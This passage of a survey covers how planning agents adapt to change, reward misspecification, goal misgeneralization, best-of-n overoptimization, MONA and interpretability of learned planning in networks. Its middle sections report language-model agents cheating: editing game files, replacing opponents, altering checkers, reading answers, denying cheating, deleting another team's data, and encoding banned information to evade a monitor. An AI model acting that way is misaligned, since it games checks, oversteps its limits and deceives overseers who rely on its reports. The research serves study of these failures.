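A follow-up, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022), simplified the test by measuring performance throughout the environment during phase 2 itself and classifying each method as adaptive or not. The paper tested PlaNet, which searches a learned model when it acts, and DreamerV2, which uses its model to train a policy. Each had to move a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets, using only camera images. Both systems learned the first phase well but failed to adapt in the second.

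Wan and colleagues identified four causes. One is that some methods update a state's value only when the agent visits that state. In phase 2, the agent visits only the area around T1, so its values elsewhere still reflect the old reward. The researchers believe this partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero trains its value function on the states it has visited, and its search relies on those values.

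Another cause is that some models predict more than one step ahead. A model that predicts the state two steps ahead from the current state and action must assume something about the second action. If it learned from an agent that always went to T1, it predicts that any first step will be followed by a step toward T1. In the earlier maze experiments, agents with one-step models had a regret of about 1,700 steps, while those with five-step models of this kind had about 34,800. Methods that use these models can learn a single task as fast as others, so ordinary benchmarks do not reveal the problem.

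The other two causes come from how neural networks learn. PlaNet and DreamerV2 store past experience in a replay buffer and train their models on random samples from it. With a large buffer, most samples in phase 2 still showed the old reward, so the model kept overestimating T1. Emptying the buffer when the reward changed let the model learn the new value of T1, but it forgot the rewards everywhere else because it was no longer trained on them, a problem neural networks are prone to called "catastrophic forgetting".

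Decision-time planning has less of an advantage when the agent's model is a neural network. The parcel robot can correct one entry on its map without changing the others, but a neural network stores its predictions in shared parameters, so correcting one prediction can change others. PlaNet planned at decision time but still failed because the model it searched was wrong.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a partial fix. A full replay buffer usually discards its oldest sample overall. The paper's version discards the oldest sample from the neighbourhood of the new one, so new experience near T1 replaces old experience near T1, and samples from the rest of the environment remain. To decide which states are neighbours, the researchers first trained a network to give similar representations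 to states one action apart.

With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted and came close to the best possible score in phase 2. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 with an ordinary large buffer, and about 1, the correct value, with the new buffer. On Mountain Car, a simpler planner adapted with the new buffer while storing about 30,000 samples. With the best ordinary buffer, it stored 4.5 million samples and failed to adapt.

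Experiments have shown the repair to work only for changed rewards, in tasks that random movement can explore and where the goal is about 25 actions away. If a door closes, the distances between states change too, so what the agent has learned about which states are neighbours becomes outdated. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also caution that longer tasks may require better planning as well as better data.

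### Newer tests of learned world models

Researchers have since studied changes in how the world works. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a planner should, in principle, cope well with these, because a small change in the world can require a very different policy but only a small correction to the model. But it also points out that the longer training continues, the more the model specializes in the situations that the current policy produces. The change may then force the agent into situations that its model predicts poorly.

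An agent can respond to change by detecting it and discarding old data. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its own prediction errors. When they indicate that the world has changed, it drops old experience but keeps the part of its network that interprets observations, so it has less to relearn. An agent can also prepare for change. The system in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on many variations of an environment, then uses a few seconds of experience in a new one to compute a small adjustment to its model, without retraining the rest. It adapted better than the alternatives in simulated walking and object-handling tasks. However, each test environment came from the same known family as the training environments, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the system would handle unforeseen changes.

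Without such preparation, an agent can take much longer to adapt. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent driving a real scale-model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change in how the car handled, and about 40,000 to adjust from a simulator to the real car.

### Language-model agents whose tools change

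Language-model agents do much of their work through tools, such as functions that read a file or query a database, and these tools can fail or change. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) made functions unavailable while agents were using them, but ensured that another combination could still complete the task. The agents struggled to find and carry out a backup plan.

Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, tested whether agents can revise what they have learned about their tools. The agent had 28 tools and had to complete five tasks in order, such as finding a corrupted log file. The researchers replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes, so the agent had to learn what each tool did by trying it. In one condition, seven of the codes swapped tools between tasks. Other conditions added random failures or strict limits on the number of steps.

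Across 15 models, the share of runs in which an agent completed all five tasks fell from 93% with ordinary names to 3% with coded names and all three complications. Most of this fall came from hiding the names rather than from change, since hiding them alone reduced the share to 32%. Switching codes between tasks reduced it further to 23%.

The strongest models usually completed the tasks despite the switches, but they needed many more actions:

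| Model | Runs completed, codes fixed | Runs completed, codes switched | Actions, codes fixed | Actions, codes switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 116 | 194 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 81 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 95 | 163 |

Another method takes far fewer actions. Suppose the agent calls the code that used to read files, and that code now lists users. The agent can look up the old code for listing users and call that next. The codes switch in a closed loop, so repeating this step leads to the file reader after at most six extra calls. Toh and colleagues calculate that this method would take an average of 4.25 extra actions per switch, or 17 over a run with four switches. The three models used about 70 to 80. They tried codes one after another or returned to codes that no longer worked, instead of following the loop. Giving them more time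 to reason raised completion rates, but mainly by allowing more of the same trial and error.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the low-effort method is only guaranteed to work if the agent has identified every tool before the first switch. By then, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. Real software updates also rarely swap the names of working tools. A more realistic change keeps a tool's name and inputs but alters what it does. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) includes a test in which a tool that used to multiply a number by 0.5 now multiplies it by 0.1. The tool's description gives the new rule, so an agent that still expects the old result is relying on what it learned in training.

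Toh and colleagues also gave four models a written record of what each tool did, which the models could update as they worked. When the codes were switched, this record raised the average completion rate by 14 percentage points. Some models also called outdated codes less often, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 2.4 such calls per task to 2.8. A written record helps only if the agent removes entries that are no longer true. PlaNet and DreamerV2 had the same difficulty with large replay buffers.

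## Experiments with goals that are badly specified

A planner with an accurate model and a thorough search can still bring about the wrong result if its goal is wrong. Sometimes the designer states the goal badly, and sometimes the agent learns an unintended goal from adequate feedback.

Suppose the parcel robot earns a point whenever it puts down a parcel in the office. It may learn to pick up and put down the same parcel all day, which earns a high score because the designer misstated the goal. Now suppose it earns a point only for delivering a new parcel, but the office was always at the east end of a corridor during training. The robot may learn just to go east. If the office then moves, the robot still goes east and scores nothing, even though the reward was correct.

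Reward hacking is exploiting a misstated reward, while goal misgeneralization is competently pursuing a goal that matched the reward only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward hacker scores well on its training reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly.

People misstate goals partly because they cannot repeat the agent's search. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the policy the agent computes for it does not meet the user's expectations. The causes it lists include users' mistaken beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to predict what a reward will lead to.

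### More capable agents with a misstated goal

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage when their goal is misstated. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each environment, they wrote a true reward and one or more proxies for it, nine proxies in all. They trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on the true reward.

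In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the trained policy controls some of the cars. The true goal includes a short average commute, but the proxy replaces this with a high average speed. Small networks learned to let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down.

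An invented calculation shows how stopping a car can raise the average speed. Ten cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 11 drive at 25 metres per second and cover three kilometres in 120 seconds. If it waits, the other ten drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. With the stopped car counted as zero, the average speed rises from 25 to 27.3 metres per second. But if that car is still on the ramp after ten minutes, the average journey takes at least 145 seconds.

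With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less of the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, because the policy switched to a different strategy above a certain network size. Someone who extrapolated from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic while the proxy score stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

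Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents, so checking this correlation gives a designer limited reassurance. Pan and colleagues also tried to flag bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

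Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. The insulin result depends partly on which measure is defined as the true reward. The proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment, so larger networks were classed as misaligned because they reduced the risk at greater expense.

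### A wrong goal learned from correct feedback

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

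Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, Shah and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere. Another approach is to keep training the agent on the altered levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent pursued the coin after such training, without receiving any reward there. Designers can easily vary the coin's position once they notice that it is always at the end of the level, but in a more complicated task they may not know which features to separate.

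An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Keys were scarce in training. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

The agents in both studies acted from learned policies without searching, so these experiments do not show directly what lookahead adds. The CoinRun study gives a hint, because its training method produced a value function as well as a policy. The value function rated the end of the level highly, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was in view. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value function rated the position just in front of the wall highest, but the policy ran through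 the wall all 114 times because it had learned to go right.

A search that relied on this value function, as MuZero's search relies on its own, would probably have led the agent to the wall instead of the coin. Search would help if somebody had programmed the coin into the goal test, as the office is programmed into the parcel robot's. It would not help in this way if the planner had learned to predict rewards from the same training levels, because "the coin" and "the end of the level" would predict reward equally well.

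### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-*n* selection is one of the simplest forms of search. A language model writes *n* answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, so its score is a proxy for quality. Increasing *n* adds search without changing the language model or the goal, so researchers can see what the extra search does.

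As *n* grows, the chosen answers depart further from what the model would normally write. If no two answers tie, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones is

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To derive this, let *u* be the fraction of all possible answers that score below the chosen one. For a single random answer, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* answers, *u* has probability density *n* · *u*^(*n*−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The divergence is about 1.8 for 16 answers and only about 4.5 for 256.

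Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on quality. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained proxy reward models on its judgments. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the change in the gold score closely follows

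*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n, and *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how fast the proxy stops being useful. Both depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it was trained on. If α = 1 and β = 0.3 (invented values), best-of-n works best at *d* = α/(2β), about 1.67, which corresponds to 43 answers. Beyond that, more search makes the result worse. The whole gain disappears at about 180,000 answers. The number is this large because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

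A second invented example shows how this can happen with a good proxy. Half of a model's answers are bad and score 0, 49% are good and score 1, and 1% are worthless but contain a trick that earns a score of 2. Tiny differences break ties. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.92.

| Answers to choose from | Average proxy score | Good answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
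| 1 | 0.51 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 90% |
| 8 | 1.07 | 92% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 85% |
| 64 | 1.47 | 53% |
| 256 | 1.92 | 8% |

A small search mostly removes bad answers, while a large one mostly finds answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model makes the same errors in both cases, so the harm comes from selecting whatever looks best, as with the optimizer's curse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar result for training on human feedback. It treats the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and an irrelevant feature, and gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability.

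Over-optimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that results from these methods fit the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

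The simplest precaution is to stop at a moderate *n*, but choosing it requires an independent measure of quality. Combining several reward models helps because they may not all overrate the same bad answers, though research cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that this does not eliminate reward hacking. The paper also cites 2025 work on "soft" best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T). The temperature T sets how strongly the choice favors high scores. In the example, with T = 0.5 and a very large number of answers, 78% of the chosen answers would be good. That is below the 92% for ordinary best-of-8, but the percentage does not collapse as *n* increases.

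### Language models told to win

An agent that can run commands has more ways to satisfy a badly stated goal. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess program. Some reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they act, tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the program. They sometimes did so without any hint that normal play would fail, whereas older models generally needed such a hint.

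*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a similar experiment with tic-tac-toe. The opponent played perfectly, so no legal strategy could beat it. The models most often cheated by editing the file that stored the position, for example to remove the opponent's pieces or take an extra turn. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to replace the opponent's program with a weaker one. When told to avoid losing, models frequently quit the game. These models acted off the board, which according to Arbital is the only way a perfect tic-tac-toe player can surprise people. The instruction to win left out the requirement to win by playing, and the agent could edit files.

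More reasoning seems to make models exploit loopholes more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often they did this, and so did asking a model to reason for longer. The study could not establish how much of the increase came from exploits that the companies had accidentally rewarded in training and how much came from the style of reasoning itself.

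A model that considers more options has more chances to find a loophole, although long reasoning is not the same as lookahead. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that checks the work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that 72% of the reward-hacking episodes in Thaman's study included an explicit rationale, often one that treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These written rationales suggest that many exploits are not accidental.

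### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan published comparable figures for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's results with figures from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

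| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of them are among the most advanced. Capability alone therefore does not determine cheating, and developers can evidently reduce it as capability grows, at least on tasks like these. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, more capable agents tended to cheat more. But they kept the proxy fixed and did not try to correct the agents, so the two results do not conflict.

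Other tests give much higher rates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the web for published solutions or reading the answers from the test system's files.

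Kouremetis then told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, and in a third version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Much of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system. This resembles the guardrail problem described earlier, where ruling out one strategy leads a planner to the nearest remaining one.

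Teammates' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A model's cheating rate therefore describes its behaviour under particular instructions and with particular teammates. None of these experiments varied how far ahead an agent looked, so they cannot show how much of the cheating depends on planning.

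### Training with a short horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) varied the horizon. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. It targets reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action earns little by itself but sets up a large undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the discounted sum of present and later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of the present action, so the agent learns to choose the action *a_t* in state *s_t* that maximizes

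r(*s_t*, *a_t*) + A(*s_t*, *a_t*).

The approval A is high if the overseer expects the action to be useful later. The agent can therefore learn long strategies, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. An action that prepares a hack gets no reward from the hack's later success. The overseer does not have to recognize the hack for this to work, as long as the preparation does not look especially useful.

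Two of the three test environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had only two steps. In the programming task, the agent wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer is the same, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests did not influence how the agent learned to write them. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

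In the loan task, the agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its decisions changed. The same change did not affect the MONA agent's performance, which was about the best possible without using nationality.

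The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the cleanest test of lookahead because the agent is a true planner. It pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid, gaining 1 point per box and losing 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The researchers computed the agent's policy from an exact model and changed only its horizon and the quality of the approval.

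Suppose the honest solution takes six steps and earns 0.94 points, while the hack takes 20 steps and earns 1.80. A planner that counts only the next ten steps has no reason to block the camera, but one that counts 20 does. In the experiment, when approval was accurate, agents with short horizons did the task as intended and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When approval was less accurate, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed at all, but even when approval was very noisy, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

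A short horizon can thus protect against an error in the goal, as it protected against errors in the model in the work of Jiang and colleagues, but for a different reason. A long plan based on a wrong model does not work as predicted, whereas the long plan in Camera Dropbox worked perfectly but achieved a badly specified goal.

### The cost and limits of MONA

By design, a MONA agent gives up strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate in advance, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. Their experiments do not show how much performance MONA would lose in realistic work, because two-step tasks and a small grid offer little room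 for brilliant long-term strategies.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The length of a step therefore matters, because an agent that writes a whole program in one step has plenty of room to cheat within it. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

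Overseers must base approval on what they expect an action to lead to, not on watching what happens. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to slip hints about nationality to that copy, and the hack returned. Overseers therefore cannot test an action and reward it if it works, although that would often be the easiest way to judge it.

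Some researchers doubt that MONA is worth the lost performance. If developers can see most long-term hacks, they can correct them directly without giving up performance. Supporters can reply that the method is for hacks nobody notices, but then it is hard to know when to accept the lost performance. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an older objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an agent trained with a short horizon may still learn to plan internally over a longer one. MONA removes the reward for learning multi-step hacks, but it does not guarantee that an agent won't pursue them.

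*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined whether a learned overseer could supply the approval. Heath first confirmed the original difference between ordinary training and MONA, using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for a neural-network version of the task. Ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. This checked the published figures but did not independently repeat the training.

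Heath then replaced the ideal approval with classifiers that estimated whether an action was part of intended behaviour or hacking. His best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to exploit it. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, which would not be available for a hack that nobody had recognized.

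## Looking inside trained networks for planning

The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level had no search in its code, but it was not necessarily a reflex agent. Training can produce procedures that nobody designed. A network might internally predict the results of several actions and choose among them, which would make it a planner.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for network settings that earn a high reward. A trained network that also searches is a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks to encourage learned optimization,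 because one compact search procedure can replace a huge number of stored reactions.

A robot that has learned a habit would fail differently from one that has learned to plan toward the wrong goal. A parcel robot with a habit of going east would stop at the first locked door. If it had instead learned to plan, but with the east end of the building as its goal, it would take the detour around the door and reliably reach the east end, even when the parcel should go elsewhere.

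### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A sufficiently versatile agent may have to contain a model of its environment, which is one ingredient of planning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that take a goal as input. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes that the agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the state completely, that the environment's probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other.

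Under these assumptions, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The observer asks the agent to push it ten times and get it to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent has to commit to one of these results with its first action, say by turning left or right. When *k* is 2, "more than two" has a 62% chance, so a competent agent chooses it. When *k* is 3, "at most three" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from the switch that the door opens on about three pushes in ten.

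Longer goals give more precise estimates. With δ = 0.1, the error bound for this door is 22 percentage points when *n* is 11, 7 points when *n* is 101, and 2 points when *n* is 1,001. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.1%, the bound at *n* = 101 is nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models' error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

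*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that competence at a much smaller class of goals is enough.

The agent must still be versatile, however. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that a policy optimal for a single reward contains only part of the information about its environment. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent is not competent across the required goals, its policy may suit a different environment equally well, so an observer cannot tell from the policy which environment is real. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that only pursues goals it must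 achieve in one step.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. If the parcel robot stored directions to every destination overnight, for example, an observer could reconstruct much of the map from them, even though the robot would only look up directions when it moved. To find out whether an agent uses its model to plan, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

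### Probes and interventions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact. A powerful probe might compute the fact itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes that receive only the network's original input.

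Even a good probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe detects. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many steps ahead, but counting by twos requires no plan.

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and measure how its behaviour changes. They can remove a piece of information, strengthen it, or copy activations from one run into another (activation patching). For example, a probe might detect a signal in a robot's network for whether the corridor door is locked. If researchers switch that signal to "locked" while the door is open and the robot takes the detour, the signal influences its route. Large changes can disrupt a network in ways that never occur naturally, so a careful experiment includes random changes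 of similar size for comparison.

### Future moves in a chess network

Networks can play strong chess without search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether one of them, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, looks ahead internally when run without its usual tree search. They used positions in which the network finds a single best line of play: a move, the opponent's reply and a second move.

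"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports experiments on Leela Chess Zero. The researchers replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered position. The square where its second move would land was unusually important to its choice of first move. They also found components that carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves. A simple probe of the network's activations predicted the second move with 92% accuracy.

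The patching shows that information about a future move affects the present one, but not that the network compares several lines. In a familiar tactical pattern, the first and second moves often occur together, so a network could have learned them as a unit. The experiments also covered only positions with one clear line, where there is less to compare.

### How a Sokoban network forms a plan

The most detailed evidence comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without a model of the game or a search procedure. The network has a memory and passes information through its layers several times before each move. It rivalled programs built to plan, and it solved more puzzles when given extra computing time before its first move.

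Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network of this kind often made pointless moves at the start of a puzzle, although every step carried a penalty. It made fewer of them when the researchers gave it extra computation before it moved. These moves apparently gave the network time to work out a solution.

Complicated learned rules might also produce such behaviour, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked for the plan itself. The board in this study has 8 × 8 squares, and the network has three layers that it runs three times per move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained probes on the 32 numbers for a single square to answer two questions:

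- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

The probes' possible outputs are up, down, left, right and never. Each probe had only 160 parameters, but they did far better than probes that received the raw board. When drawn as arrows on the board, their outputs usually form connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

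The arrows show how a plan develops during the first few moves:

1. Pieces of several routes appear at the same time. Some grow forward from the boxes and others grow backward from the targets.
2. If an attractive short route turns out to be blocked, a longer one replaces it. Sometimes the plan also changes which box goes to which target.
3. With more time, the plan improves. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the network ran 15 extra times, and the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely.

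The researchers then edited the agent's plans in levels they had designed with a short route and a long route. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. The agent normally takes the short route. Using vectors they had found with the probes, the researchers marked squares along the short route as "never" and pointed the first arrow toward the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

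| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random changes also diverted the agent fairly often, but their success varied widely between sets of directions. Changes based on the probes worked much more reliably, and the decoded arrows also shifted to the new route. The paper also examined the network at 50 points early in its training. The clearer the plan was in the network's memory, the more the network benefited from extra time.

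The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the arrows change. A second study by Taufeeque and colleagues, from 2025, adds to this evidence by tracing the connections that change the arrows. Some connections extend a route by one square in the direction of a push, so they contain part of a model of how moves work. At an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can form.

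This network's design suits the puzzle unusually well because its memory is laid out like the board and it can repeat a local calculation many times. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also reports signs of planning in Mini PacMan and in a standard image-processing network that plays Sokoban, but it leaves open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

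In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave a team of AI agents the trained network and the research question, but not the original paper or web access. The agents recovered 76% of the paper's main findings on average, although they missed the two-way search and did worse on interventions than on probes. This is a weak replication because the agents' language models may have been trained on text about the original study.

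### Rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and its code contains no step that compares possible endings. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether it plans anyway, because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". They used a tool that separates activations into features that each respond to a recognizable concept. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

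In 25 poems, the inserted word appeared in the new line 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Anthropic does not publish the model's weights, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on it and turned to open models.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the future word so that it fits. A model that chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line does not plan backward.

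Researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is …". The next words should be "an accountant", so a model must anticipate the noun to choose the right article. The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

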